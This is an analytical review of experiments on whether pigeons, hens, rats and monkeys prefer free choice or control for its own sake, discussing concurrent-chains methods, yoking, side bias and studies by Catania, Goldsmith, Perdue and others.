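# Do Animals Value Choice and Control for Their Own Sake?

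## How to test whether an animal values choice or control

When pigeons, rats and monkeys can choose between two situations with equal food rewards, they sometimes prefer the one that gives them a further choice. Animals also act to start, stop or undo events that someone would otherwise impose on them. Many will press a lever for food even when the same food is freely available in a dish beside them, which researchers call contrafreeloading.

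This is puzzling if food is all the animal wants. It should then be indifferent between two equally quick routes to the same meal, and it should not work for food it can get without working. If it does prefer one route, or works anyway, something besides the food is attracting it. One possibility is a drive for control, an inherited motive that makes having control rewarding in itself. More ordinary explanations are hard to rule out, because an animal that gains choice or control almost always gains something else too.

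### Four claims that need different evidence

Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, define choice as selecting from more than one alternative. Control is the ability to change, by one's own action, whether or when an event happens. Choosing is only one way to exercise control. A rat with a single lever that stops a noise controls the noise, even though it cannot choose between different noises.

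An animal may *prefer to choose*, meaning that it enters a situation with two usable options rather than one. It may *prefer to cause an event*, as when it works for a pellet that it could have had without working. It may be *better off with control*, which is a claim about its health or behaviour, not its preferences. Englund and Cronin cite an experiment in which monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had about as much of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood as monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys without control had more. The experiment did not test whether the monkeys would pick a room with a lever over an equally quiet room without one. Finally, an animal may *resist being controlled*. For example, a mouse might switch off a light whenever the experimenter turns it on, yet turn the same light on by itself at other times. The mouse evidently doesn't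 dislike the light, and it may not prefer having more options either.

One of these claims can be true when another is false, yet researchers often cite evidence for one as support for another. Englund and Cronin themselves point out that most research on control has studied starting and stopping events, not choosing.

### What else comes with a choice

The obvious experiment is to put more options on one side than on the other and see which side the animal chooses. The result is hard to interpret because the side with more options usually has other attractions too. *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (Perdue, Evans and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a bowl of bananas against a bowl of bananas and apples. A monkey that goes to the mixed bowl may want to choose, but it may also like variety, notice the more colourful bowl first, or just want an apple.

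Pigeon laboratories replace the bowls with small lit discs, or keys, that the bird pecks. In a *free choice*, two or more available responses can each produce the reward, such as pecks on either of two keys, while in a *forced choice* only one can. Using keys removes the apples, but the options can still differ in more than choice. When Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, compared two working keys with one, the free choice also had twice as many lights. An experimenter can equalise the lights by adding a second key to the forced choice and never rewarding pecks on it, a condition known as extinction. But if the unrewarded key has its own colour, the bird can tell from the colours which key produces food. Catania's pigeons preferred informative colours to uninformative ones, so information rather than choice might attract them to an option.

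Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, avoided this problem by lighting four keys in both situations. Green keys could produce food and red keys could not. The free choice had three green keys and one red, and the forced choice had one green and three red. Because both displays split two colours three to one, they matched in number, variety and information, but differed in how many keys could produce food.

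A bird may still prefer the free choice because three keys in the colour that signals food look better than one. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, reply that the preference does not reliably grow as experimenters add alternatives, which it should if each extra key added its own appeal. A bird may also have a favourite spot to peck. If the odd colour moves at random among four keys, the favourite spot yields food on three visits out of four in the free choice but only one out of four in the forced choice. The bird would then prefer the free choice because of that one spot. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference*, a 2026 pigeon experiment, tested this explanation.

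### Concurrent chains

All these comparisons need a way to find out which situation the bird prefers. The standard method is *concurrent chains*, a two-stage procedure in which the animal's responses in the first stage decide which situation it enters in the second. *Choosing to choose* (Goldsmith, 2013), a thesis on hens, used a typical version, described below.

1. Two keys light up. This stage is the *initial link*. Each key has its own timer, which runs out at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds (a variable-interval schedule).
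2. The first peck on a key after its timer has run out opens the second stage, or *terminal link*, that belongs to that key. Behind one key lies a terminal link with two working keys, and behind the other a terminal link with one.
3. In the terminal link a *fixed-interval schedule* applies: the first peck after a set time, 20 seconds in this case, produces food. The hen eats for three seconds, and the initial link returns.

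The measure of preference is the share of initial-link pecks that goes to each key. Because the timers are irregular, a bird cannot know which peck will work, so it keeps trying both keys instead of settling on one, and its pecks divide in a graded way. Catania, de Souza and Ono added a rule that the first peck after switching keys could never open a terminal link, so that switching itself earned nothing.

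Counting pecks with the free and forced choices side by side would not reliably measure preference, because the number of pecks depends on what the experimenter rewards. If one key rewards only fast pecking and another only slow pecking, the bird will peck the first far more often, whichever key it prefers. Concurrent chains avoid this problem because the rule for pecking in the second stage, the terminal link, does not apply in the first. Both initial-link keys follow the same kind of schedule, so a lasting difference between them should come from the terminal links they lead to or from a bias toward one side. In Catania's 1975 experiments, preferences did not depend on how the birds pecked in the terminal links.

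If the procedure's two timers run independently, a hen that spends most of its time on the left key will miss some openings on the right. It then enters the left terminal link more often and gets more of its food there, which may lead it to spend even more time on the left key. Goldsmith corrected for this in later experiments by linking the timers to equalise the number of entries, and the hens' preference was weaker.

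### The arithmetic of a small preference

Birds tend to favor one side. In pilot work by Catania, de Souza and Ono, one pigeon pecked the left initial-link key so heavily that differences between the terminal links had no visible effect at first. Researchers usually correct for this by measuring how the bird divides its pecks when both terminal links are the same, then counting preference as a departure from that baseline. But as Cerutti and Catania (1986) point out in *Rapid determinations of preference in multiple concurrent-chain schedules*, baselines drift, so one measured last month may not hold today.

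The solution is to swap the two terminal links within each session. In the 2005 experiment, the initial-link keys showed either circles or plus signs, chosen at random every thirty seconds of initial-link time. Under one pattern, the left key led to condition A and the right key to condition B. Under the other, this was reversed. A bird that only likes the left side will peck left under both patterns, whereas a bird that likes A will peck whichever key leads to A.

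Catania, de Souza and Ono explain the calculation with made-up figures. Say that 64% of pecks go left when A is on the left, and 28% go left when A is on the right. The difference is

0.64 − 0.28 = 0.36,

and the baseline lies somewhere between the two figures, roughly at their midpoint:

(0.64 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.46.

So this bird leans slightly to the right whatever lies behind the keys, and on top of that it has a marked preference for A. It is tempting to halve the difference and report a shift of 0.18 in each direction. The paper advises against this, since equal shifts need not mean equal things. From a baseline of 0.30, a fall to 0.15 uses up half the room below, while a rise to 0.45 uses less than a quarter of the room above. (The paper is not quite consistent here. Its text gives preferences as whole differences, but the caption to its graph describes half-differences, so a reader comparing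 its values with another laboratory's should check which measure each one used.)

Real preferences for free choice are much smaller than 0.36. The paper gives a typical result as 0.525 with the free choice on the left and 0.475 with it on the right, a difference of 0.05. It estimates that a pigeon might show about the same preference for a key that gives 52.5 rewards an hour over one that gives 47.5.

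With an effect that small, the swap is essential. If the bird from the worked example, with its baseline of 0.46, had a typical liking for free choice, it would make about 48.5% of its pecks on the left when the free choice was there. An experimenter who tested only that arrangement would conclude that the bird slightly avoids free choice.

### Yoking

Concurrent chains can show what an animal prefers. To find out whether control benefits the animal, experimenters need to compare conditions in which the same events occur and only the animal's control over them differs.

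*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) defines control by comparing the probability of an outcome if an animal performs an act with its probability if the animal does not. The animal can control the outcome if these probabilities differ for at least one act. Suppose a shock ends within five seconds half the time, whether or not a rat turns a wheel. Relief often follows turning the wheel, but turning it does not make relief more likely. To distinguish this from control, the rat must be sensitive to what happens when it does not turn the wheel.

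Seligman and Maier ran the classic experiment based on this idea with dogs in 1967, and later work mostly used rats. One rat receives shocks to the tail and can end each one by turning a wheel. A second rat is in a *yoked condition*: its shocks start and stop with the first rat's, but its own wheel does nothing. A third rat sits in the apparatus and gets no shock. Because the first two rats receive equally strong shocks at the same times, the amount of shock cannot be the reason if the yoked rat later does worse. Comparing them with the third rat shows whether the shocks did harm and how much of that harm control prevented.

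One old objection to this design is statistical. Suppose that half of all rats are sensitive, suffer 3 units of harm per second of shock, and turn the wheel after 2 seconds. The other half suffer 1 unit per second and turn it after 6 seconds. Every rat with a working wheel then suffers 6 units of harm. The yoked rats, paired at random, get 2 or 6 seconds of shock regardless of their own sensitivity, so they suffer 8 units on average. The yoked group looks a third worse off, even though feeling in control helped none of the rats. Some critics think this flaw can't be fixed.

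Baratta and colleagues report that some effects of shock, such as a weaker liking for sugar water and less running in a wheel, are just as large in rats that could end the shocks as in yoked rats that could not. This is evidence against the explanation that the yoked rats simply had a rougher time, because if they had, we would expect these effects to be larger in them too. Control, like choice, also brings information. Yoking doesn't remove that difference in information, because a rat that ends its own shocks knows when they are about to end.

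The two methods can be combined. Perdue and colleagues gave monkeys four short computer tasks and, before each round, a choice between two icons. One icon let the monkey pick the order of the tasks. The other had the computer set the order, either at random or by copying the monkey's own most recent pick. Either way, the monkey did all four tasks, moved the cursor to each task's icon, and could earn the same number of pellets. The random order is a poor comparison because a monkey that picks the order can put its favourite and perhaps quickest tasks first, and so get its pellets sooner. Copying the monkey's own order removes that advantage. When the computer did this, the preference for choosing was weaker and fewer monkeys showed it.

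Yoking an animal to itself also avoids the mismatch between sensitive and insensitive partners. But the copied order reflects what the monkey wanted earlier, so only a monkey that is choosing now can act on a change in preference. Perdue and colleagues answer that each monkey's preferred order stayed highly consistent, which makes this problem small.

### What could explain a preference

Suppose an animal still prefers choice or control after all these precautions. Four kinds of explanation remain in play:

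- *An inherited drive*: evolution favoured animals that find control rewarding in itself.
- *Learned value*: the animal has found in the past that what it wants at the moment is more often available where there are several options.
- *Information seeking*: the animal is after knowledge about where, when or how food comes, and choosing or acting happens to supply it.
- *A side effect of the procedure*: some feature of the apparatus or the schedule, such as a favourite key, produces the preference.

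Better apparatus can control for side effects, and matched displays for some kinds of information. Separating an inherited drive from learned value is harder, because an adult pigeon that was born liking options would divide its pecks in the same way as one that learned to like them. Catania and Sagvolden left both explanations open for their pigeons.

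## Pigeons and hens offered free choice or forced choice

Most experiments on free choice in birds follow from A. Charles Catania's 1975 finding that his pigeons preferred two working keys to one. Over the next thirty years, he and his colleagues varied the number, colour, size and payoff of the keys to see whether something other than choice was attracting the birds. The preference kept reappearing, though it was usually small. Other laboratories have had more mixed results, and some of their pigeons preferred to have no choice while others seemed indifferent.

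### Two keys against one

Catania used a box with six keys. The two lower keys, both white, were used for the initial links. One led to a pair of keys at the upper left, which could turn blue or amber, and the other to a pair at the upper right, which could turn green or red. Both keys of a pair lit up for a free choice, and only one lit up for a forced choice. The wait for food was the same on both sides, but the birds pecked more on the lower key that led to the free choice.

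Catania could not rule out that the extra light attracted the birds, because equalising the lights also introduced information, as described earlier. He did rule out variety as the reason his pigeons liked informative colours, using a comparison in which every key produced food but one side had keys of two colours and the other had keys of only one.

In 2013, Goldsmith repeated the comparison of two keys with one, using six hens. The hens began with fourteen sessions in which each side had a single working key. In the eight conditions that followed, one side had two keys and the other had one, and the sides swapped each time. In half of these conditions, the forced-choice key kept its colour but appeared at random in one of two places. In the other half, it kept its place but changed colour at random. A hen that disliked green, or the key on the far right, would have had no reason to avoid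 the forced choice in every condition. Like the pigeons, the hens preferred the side with two keys.

This preference was weaker once Goldsmith linked the two initial-link timers. In a third experiment, she kept the timers linked and cut the average initial-link wait from 30 seconds to 10, hoping to strengthen the preference. It was still weaker than with the unlinked timers, which probably produced part of the original result. The thesis therefore extends Catania's finding to a second species, but less firmly than its first experiment alone would suggest.

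### Equal lights and equal room to peck

Catania and Sagvolden avoided the problem of the extra light by using four-key displays, with three green keys for the free choice and one for the forced choice. Their pigeons consistently preferred the free choice. Catania and Sagvolden also lengthened the fixed interval in steps, from 10 to 20 to 30 seconds, and Goldsmith reports that the preference grew over these steps in two of the four birds.

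This growth would make sense if entering a free choice gave a bird a small, immediate reward of constant size. Food counts for less the longer the bird has to wait for it, so the small reward would make up more of the total appeal when the interval is long. Catania, de Souza and Ono used this argument to justify a long interval in their own experiment. However, the support for it is weak because it comes from only two of four birds.

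Three green keys also give a bird more green surface to peck than one. In a preliminary study, Catania and Reich (1982, *Key area versus number of keys in the pigeon's preference*) made the area equal and still found that pigeons preferred two keys to one.

Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, looked at this more closely with small, medium and large keys. When single keys differed only in size, pigeons typically preferred medium to small but were indifferent between medium and large. They usually preferred one medium key to two small keys, but reliably preferred two medium keys to one large key.

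Comparing two medium keys with one large key is the fairer test of whether pigeons prefer a choice, because they hardly care about size in that range. With two small keys against one medium key, a bird had to give up a size it liked to get a choice, and usually it didn't. Roughly, then, the preference for choice can decide which option a bird picks when little else differs, but it usually isn't strong enough to make up for smaller keys.

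Cerutti and Catania conclude that the birds' preference depends on the number of separate *operants* (kinds of response that can each earn a reward), not the amount of room for pecking. Catania and Reich go further and say that the birds were not seeking a chance to vary their pecking. Equal pecking area doesn't quite establish this, because two keys in different places still allow more varied movements than one key. A better test would give the birds two working keys and see whether they still prefer the free choice when they peck only one of them.

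### An option the birds almost never took

*Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, the 2005 paper by Catania, de Souza and Ono, describes such a test. The authors compare it to choosing a restaurant. A diner who nearly always orders seafood may still slightly prefer a restaurant that serves both seafood and meat over one that serves only seafood. The pigeon version had three stages.

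1. One initial-link key led to a single yellow key and the other to a single red key. Both paid on the same fixed interval, which the experimenters gradually lengthened to 40 seconds. This stage typically lasted eight to ten weeks. It taught the birds the procedure and also showed whether they preferred one of the colours.
2. The initial-link keys stayed dark, and single coloured keys lit up at irregular times. Green paid after 20 seconds, yellow paid after 40 seconds, and red never paid. The experimenters continued until the birds had nearly stopped pecking red and pecked green faster than yellow. This took at least three weeks for two of the birds and about sixty sessions for the other three.
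3. The initial links returned. The free choice now consisted of the green key with the yellow key, and the forced choice consisted of the green key with the red key.

Each terminal link ended with the first delivery of food. Because green delivered food in half the time yellow did, the birds pecked mainly at green and got all their food from it. They typically pecked yellow and red at well below 1% of the rate for green, and one bird, Pigeon 41, never pecked either. Food and pecking were therefore almost the same on both sides.

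All five birds shifted toward the free choice when the third stage began, but by different amounts. The experimenters then removed the yellow key for four of them, so these birds chose between a green key alone and a green key with a red one. The experimenters later restored the yellow key for three.

| Pigeon | Colour preference in stage 1 | Green with yellow against green with red | Yellow removed | Yellow restored |
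|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Inconsistent | Small shift to free choice | Shift reversed | Shift to free choice |
| 72 | Inconsistent | Small shift to free choice | Shift reversed | Shift to free choice |
| 40 | Red | Shift to free choice | Shift reversed | Shift to free choice |
| 41 | Inconsistent | Shift to free choice, variable later | No clear reversal, more variable | Not tested |
| 43 | Fairly consistent for yellow | Brief shift, highly variable | Not tested | Not tested |

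Removing the yellow key also tested whether the birds were avoiding red rather than seeking a choice. If they were avoiding red, they should have preferred green alone to green with red. The three birds that completed the experiment showed no such preference.

Catania, de Souza and Ono count twelve changes of condition in the third stage, ten of which moved preference in the expected direction. These changes are not independent, because three of the birds contributed three each, and a preference that has just risen has more room to fall. If they were independent coin tosses, ten or more of the twelve would succeed about 2% of the time. Counting only each bird's first change, and treating Pigeon 43's brief shift as a failure as Catania and colleagues do, leaves four successes out of five. Chance alone would produce at least four about 19% of the time.

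The researchers also left out two pigeons from pilot versions. One behaved much like Pigeon 40, but faulty equipment and programming errors spoiled its first few sessions of free choice against forced choice. The other had the extreme left-key preference described earlier, and came to prefer free choice only after a complicated series of further conditions. The researchers defend these exclusions by comparing their pigeons to preparations in biology, which biologists routinely discard if they are not viable. The comparison is reasonable if they judge viability by something unrelated to the hypothesis, and they do recommend testing birds against variables with known effects. But the argument would be circular if a bird counted as unviable because it showed no steady preference for free choice.

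It is also unclear what the yellow key meant to the birds. They never earned food from it in the third stage, so they could only have learned in the earlier stages that pecking it produced food. A bird that likes to see a light it associates with food would behave the same way as a bird that values a second option. Extra alternatives reportedly do not reliably strengthen the preference, but this is only indirect evidence against this explanation. A more direct test would show the yellow light where the bird could not peck it. If the preference persisted, it would have little to do with choice.

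### The size of the preference

Catania, de Souza and Ono say that free-choice preferences are usually 0.1 or less in relative response rate, which is consistent with the 0.05 difference described earlier. They suggest that the preference may be stronger when other rewards are weak, for instance when an animal has eaten its fill. They also suggest that a small preference could have large cumulative effects if it operates in many situations, including those where the animal rarely takes one of the options.

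The number of options may affect humans and pigeons differently. Goldsmith describes computer tasks by Suzuki in which people earned points they could exchange for money. Their preference for free choice grew with the number of alternatives, provided these paid at least as well as the forced choice. In pigeons, the appeal of free choice seems to come mostly from having two options instead of one.

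A preference this small is easy to miss. If a bird picks the free choice 52.5% of the time, which matches the typical difference of 0.05, an experimenter would need about 3,100 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference with a conventional statistical test. Birds peck many times in the initial links, but a peck on one key often follows another on the same key, so 3,100 pecks contain less information than 3,100 independent choices. A bird that appears roughly indifferent in an experiment may still have a preference of the size that Catania and his colleagues usually found.

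### When pigeons avoid a choice

Some pigeons clearly prefer the forced choice. In *Escape from freedom*, Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981) gave pigeons a free choice between a short meal immediately and a four-second meal after a delay. The forced choice offered only the delayed meal. According to Goldsmith, each session had 20 trials in which the experimenters decided which side the bird entered, followed by 30 in which the bird decided. Each stage required only a single peck, and dark pauses kept the trials equal in length whatever the bird chose.

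The immediate meal lasted 2 seconds, 1 second, half a second or a quarter of a second. When it was relatively long, the pigeons generally preferred the free choice very strongly and always took the immediate meal there. This isn't evidence that they liked choosing, because only the free choice offered immediate food. When the immediate meal lasted only a quarter of a second, they began to take the delayed meal on both sides. They could now get the same meal on either side, yet they strongly preferred the side without a choice.

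Hayes and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations. Differences in how much food the birds got did not explain the result, and neither did a general dislike of two-key displays. The birds also didn't avoid the immediate-food key when it appeared outside a choice. In a further experiment, the two colours appeared in random positions, and the birds still preferred the forced choice. When the experimenters moved the forced choice to the other side for one bird, that bird followed it.

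This looks like the opposite of the 2005 result. In both experiments the pigeons mostly ignored one of the free-choice keys, but they preferred to have the slow yellow key available and preferred not to have the key with the quarter-second meal. One difference is that the yellow key offered a full meal, while a quarter of a second may be too short for a pigeon to eat anything. If so, the pigeons barely had a free choice, because only one response produced a usable reward. That still wouldn't explain why they avoided the extra key, since a useless key should only leave them indifferent.

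Sakagami and Makise (2000), in *Effects of uncertainty in outcomes on choice between compulsory and free choice*, replaced the tiny meal with an unreliable one. The free choice had one key that always gave food and one that gave food half the time, while the single key in the forced choice always gave food. Six of seven pigeons strongly preferred the forced choice. When the experimenters made the forced choice vary at random between certain and uncertain food, only one bird still preferred it.

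Sakagami and Makise explain all their results by the average chance of reward on each side. If the two keys in the free choice count equally, that side gives a reward 75% of the time on average, against 100% for a forced choice that is always rewarded. When the forced choice is also uncertain on half the occasions, both sides average 75%, so there is no longer a reason to avoid the free choice.

The same idea might seem to explain why Catania's pigeons *liked* free choice. In Catania and Sagvolden's experiment, three of the four keys produced food in the free choice and only one of four did in the forced choice, so a bird that averages over all the keys it sees should prefer the free choice. The same averaging applies to the 2005 experiment. Green can produce food at a rate of 180 meals an hour, yellow at 90, and red at zero, so green with yellow averages 135 and green with red averages 90.

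Averaging explains why pigeons avoid a choice that includes a poor option, but it doesn't explain two other results. Two equally good keys have the same average as one, yet Catania's pigeons preferred two. And when the experimenters removed the yellow key in 2005, the average on that side rose from 135 to 180, which should have strengthened the birds' preference for it, but the preference fell back toward its earlier level. Counting only the food the birds earned doesn't explain their behavior either, because by that measure the two sides were equal and the birds should have been indifferent throughout.

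### Preference for what is less recent

The preference may also depend on a bird's recent experience. Before testing pigeons, Ono (2004), in *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, gave them terminal links that both had one key, terminal links that both had two keys, or a combination of forced and free choice across sessions. In the tests, the birds quickly shifted toward the terminal links they had not experienced recently, which meant free choice after one key on both sides and forced choice after two keys on both sides.

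In a second experiment, each terminal link led to a reward only half the time. The birds shifted in the same way, but not right at the start of the test sessions. Ono concludes that recent experience mattered more than the difference between free and forced choice.

Novelty is a serious problem for any experiment in which the free choice is new and the forced choice is familiar. Goldsmith's hens had fourteen sessions with single keys before their first free choice, so novelty could explain their preference in the first free-choice condition. It explains the results of later conditions less easily, because by then the hens had encountered both kinds of terminal link daily for weeks. The same applies to Catania and Sagvolden's pigeons, which could enter either kind in every session.

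Novelty could explain the three shifts in the table's last column for the 2005 result, but not the shifts before them. When the third stage began, green with yellow and green with red were both new combinations, so novelty favored neither. When the experimenters removed the yellow key, green alone became the display the birds had seen less recently. Novelty should have drawn them toward it, but they moved away. When the yellow key came back, green with yellow was the display they had seen less recently, and they moved toward it.

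### A favourite place to peck

*The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (*Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, 2026) tested the explanation that a bird may prefer free choice only because its favourite place to peck is more often available under free choice.

The experimenters followed a procedure Ono published in 2000, in which every choice in the terminal link produced a reward half the time, so having a choice brought no extra reward. Of eleven pigeons, three significantly preferred to have a choice, seven were relatively indifferent, and one preferred not to have a choice. Two of the three birds that preferred a choice also strongly preferred one location in the terminal link.

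Unreliable rewards may make free choice more attractive, at least to humans. In *Reinforcement uncertainty enhances preference for choice in humans* (2018), 44 college students preferred free choice when rewards came half the time but not when rewards were certain. If pigeons are similar, the 2026 procedure should have made a preference for choice easier to find, so its absence in most of the birds is stronger evidence against such a preference.

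The evidence for the location explanation is thin. Two of the three birds that preferred a choice had a strong favourite location, but this means very little if most of the other eight birds also had a strong favourite. If hardly any of them did, the link is more suggestive, though it still rests on a few birds. Either way, the third bird's preference for choice needs another explanation.

Earlier experiments had tested for this problem, and the best test was Catania and Sagvolden's. They first let the odd colour move between the four keys, then fixed it at locations where the birds had pecked either relatively fast or relatively slowly. If the odd colour is on a bird's favourite key, that key is the only green one in the forced choice, but in the free choice it is red and pecking it is never rewarded. A bird that only wants its favourite key should then prefer the *forced* choice. If the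 odd colour is on a key that the bird seldom pecks, the same bird should strongly prefer the free choice. Catania and Sagvolden found that the birds consistently preferred the free choice, and that the size of the preference did not vary systematically with how fast they pecked.

The 2005 experiment controlled for location in another way. In both the free and the forced choice, the green key was always in the middle of the top row, with the yellow or red key to its left or right. The birds pecked green almost exclusively, so they pecked the same key in the same place whichever side they had chosen. The yellow key appeared on the left or right depending on which initial-link key led to it, and this arrangement reversed within each session. A favourite location could still add noise, but it could not easily produce a lasting preference for green with yellow.

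These controls make it unlikely that a favourite location explains every preference for free choice. They are weaker evidence that the preference is general, because one experiment used four birds and the other five, and Catania was an author of both. They also don't rule out an effect of location in experiments without such controls. In a concurrent-chains experiment on a different question, *Effects of Initial-link Schedule on Suboptimal Choice Are Modulated by Bias*, Austin, Gomes-Ng and colleagues found that key-location bias affected how strongly six pigeons preferred an option that led to reward less often. A location bias may therefore strengthen or hide a preference that has another cause.

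The seven indifferent birds are weak evidence against a small preference for free choice, because a pigeon that picks the free choice 52.5% of the time will look indifferent unless the experiment is very sensitive. For the same reason, the three birds with a significant preference probably had stronger preferences than Catania and his colleagues usually found, and a strong preference for one location could explain that in two of them. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the rewarded key in the same place on both sides, as in the 2005 experiment, and collecting enough choices from each of a larger group of birds to detect a preference of 52.5%.

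## Rats and monkeys offered a choice with no extra reward

Before Catania's work with pigeons, Voss and Homzie (1970), in *Choice as a value*, let rats take either of two paths through a maze, one direct and one with a choice of routes. Both paths led to the same outcome. The rats picked the one with the choice.

Monkeys have since shown similar preferences. But in the most carefully controlled experiment, most of the preference disappeared when the no-choice option gave the monkeys what they would have chosen anyway.

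### A maze with two routes

A branching path gives a rat more maze to explore as well as a choice. Rats also tend to alternate, so a rat that has just gone down one arm of a maze often takes the other next time. The branching path lets it do this and still reach the end, while the direct path is the same on every run. Ono's pigeons shifted toward whatever they had not experienced recently, and a rat could prefer the branching path for the same reason.

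*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) lists curiosity, exploration, a taste for variety and keeping one's options open among the possible reasons for seeking a choice. Munuera and colleagues argue that a preference with such a cause should weaken once it has served its purpose. For example, a rat that takes the branching path to find out where the routes go should lose interest once it has learned them. An experimenter could test this by running the rats for weeks to see whether the preference fades.

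Another check would be to replace the direct path with one that has the same junction but a dead end on one side. Both paths would then have the same number of branches, but only one would offer two working routes. The dead end would serve the same purpose as the unrewarded key in the pigeon experiments.

Munuera and colleagues ran a test with 58 people that makes curiosity a much less likely explanation for the preference for choice. Participants first learned how often each of several pictures paid. They then chose between a free option, with two pictures to pick from, and a forced option with only one. They took the free option on 64% of test trials. In one condition, the forced picture and one of the free pictures always paid, and the other free picture never did. Participants had little left to discover and no good reason to vary their picks, yet they took the free option 66% of the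 time, and this preference did not fade during the test.

The pigeon experiment in *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* has no obvious recent counterpart in rats or mice. The nearest rodent work studies whether mice seek information for its own sake. The Transmitter's *Wouldn't you like to know* describes how researchers trained thirsty mice to poke their noses into one of two ports with equal chances of reward. A similar apparatus could test whether mice prefer having a choice if one port led to two working water spouts, the other led to one, and neither gave the mouse advance information about the water.

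### Macaques that accepted poor options

In *Choice between forced- and free-choice by monkeys*, Suzuki (1999) tested long-tailed macaques on concurrent chains and varied the probability of reward. According to Perdue and colleagues, the monkeys preferred the free-choice terminal link to one that gave them only the better alternative, and they chose it more often when it contained more of the better alternatives. People behaved similarly in Suzuki's computer tasks, described earlier.

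Pigeons, by contrast, avoided a free choice that included a poor option, perhaps because they judge a choice by the average value of all the options they see. Suzuki's macaques can't have relied on that average alone, because a poor option lowers it and should have driven them away from the free choice.

Averaging or carelessness could still explain why the macaques liked the free choice more when it held more good alternatives. Each good alternative raises the average, and it also makes a careless pick more likely to be a good one. Suppose that a monkey picks at random one time in five, and that good alternatives always give a reward while poor ones do so half the time. The monkey would get a reward on 92.5% of its visits to the free choice if one of the four alternatives were good, and on 97.5% if three were. But it would get a reward 100% of the time from a single good alternative offered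 alone, so carelessness can't explain why it preferred the free choice to that option.

A monkey might prefer a free choice for reasons other than the choice itself. Having several good alternatives gives it more variety and more places to respond, and if the forced choice has fewer lights, it is also duller to look at. If the probability of reward changes along with the number of good alternatives, it is harder to tell which of these attracts the monkey.

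### Ordering four tasks

Perdue and colleagues avoided differences in reward by letting their monkeys choose only the order of four tasks. The six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys had all used an earlier version of the program, in which they picked tasks from a menu. The researchers did not keep them hungry, and the monkeys could stop working whenever they liked.

The monkeys used a joystick to move a cursor in four tasks. In one, they chased a moving circle. In another, they had to learn which of two new pictures earned a pellet and keep choosing it when it changed places. In the other two, they had to pick the picture that matched a sample, either immediately or up to 12 seconds after the sample disappeared. Each task had four trials, and each success earned one pellet, so a round of all four tasks could earn up to sixteen pellets.

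If a monkey picked the free-choice icon, it saw a menu of four task icons. It chose one, did that task, and came back to a menu of the remaining three. If it picked the other icon, it saw only one task icon at a time.

In Experiment 1, the computer replayed the monkey's own most recent order. Each monkey had ten pairs of icons, with ten practice rounds for each icon and thirty rounds in which it could pick either one. No monkey significantly preferred to choose. The capuchins picked the free-choice icon 53.5% of the time and the rhesus monkeys 51.9%. Five of the monkeys then had roughly 500 rounds with a single pair of icons, and still none showed a significant preference.

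Perdue and colleagues suspected that the monkeys were treating both icons as start buttons. To make the difference more noticeable, they had the computer put the tasks in a random order in Experiment 2. Across ten pairs of icons, with fifty rounds for each pair, again no monkey showed a significant preference. The rhesus monkeys picked free choice 54.5% of the time and the capuchins 52.5%. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but the individual scores in its table show which is which.) If fifty rounds were too few for the monkeys to respond to an icon that scrambled their tasks, their indifference after fifty rounds with the replayed order in the first part of Experiment 1 is weak evidence that they don't value choosing.

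After 500 rounds with one pair of icons, most of the monkeys did prefer choosing over the random order. Perdue and colleagues first report this preference in six of the eleven monkeys, but count seven when they return to the same data in Experiment 3. The difference is a capuchin called Gabe, who picked free choice in 250 of 390 rounds (64%). That is very unlikely to have happened by chance, so seven looks right.

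Experiment 3 added two new pairs of icons, again with about 500 rounds each. Experiment 4 brought back the replayed order for three pairs, but one capuchin was available only for the first. The averages below are calculated from the monkeys' individual scores.

| Alternative to choosing | Pair of icons | Monkeys that significantly preferred to choose | Average share of picks for free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
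| Random order | First | 7 of 11 | 59% |
| Random order | Second | 8 of 11 | 63% |
| Random order | Third | 11 of 11 | 80% |
| Monkey's own last order | First | 1 of 11 | 47% |
| Monkey's own last order | Second | 4 of 10 | 53% |
| Monkey's own last order | Third | 4 of 10 | 53% |

### What a random order takes away

A monkey that wants its tasks in a particular order will rarely get that order from the random icon. Four tasks can come in 24 orders, so a random order matches the monkey's favourite only about 4% of the time.

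A monkey that chooses the order of its tasks can also get its pellets sooner. Suppose the four tasks take 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds, and the pellets for each task arrive together when it ends. A monkey that works from the quickest task to the slowest gets pellets after 20, 50, 90 and 150 seconds, an average wait of 77.5 seconds. In a random order, it would still get sixteen pellets in 150 seconds, but the average wait would be about 94 seconds.

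Monkeys do tend to put what they like first in at least one other setting. In *Get It While It's Hot*, four rhesus monkeys could take four foods in any order. All four monkeys began with their two favourites in order of preference, and three took all four foods in that order.

Perdue and colleagues argue that the timing of pellets can't explain everything, because the monkeys already showed the preference in their first forty rounds with the third pair of icons. They think that was too little time to learn such a subtle difference. But the monkeys had already spent about 1,000 rounds with the earlier pairs. They may have learned that one icon always leads to the menu and that the menu is better, so with new icons they only had to learn which one led to it. A monkey that wanted its pellets early could learn this as quickly as one that enjoyed choosing.

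The monkeys' preference for free choice grew from 59% of picks with the first pair to 80% with the third. This counts against novelty as the explanation. If the monkeys had wanted to explore the menu or find out what the icons did, their interest should have faded over the 1,500 rounds.

### When the computer copies the monkey

The comparison with the replayed order is decisive because a monkey that values choosing should still pick the menu, even though it would have no reason to prefer either icon if it only wanted its quick tasks first.

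When Perdue and colleagues switched from the random order to the replayed one, the monkeys went from picking free choice 80% of the time on average to 47%. They had more experience by then, so inexperience can't explain the fall. Most of the preference in Experiment 3 was probably for getting the tasks in a good order.

The remaining preference for choice is small and uneven. With the third pair of icons, four of the five rhesus monkeys significantly preferred free choice, the fifth picked it 51% of the time, and none of the capuchins had a significant preference. Across all three pairs and both species, the monkeys picked free choice 50.8% of the time on average. Their scores vary so much that this average is compatible with no preference, but also with a preference of 52.5%, the typical size in Catania's pigeons.

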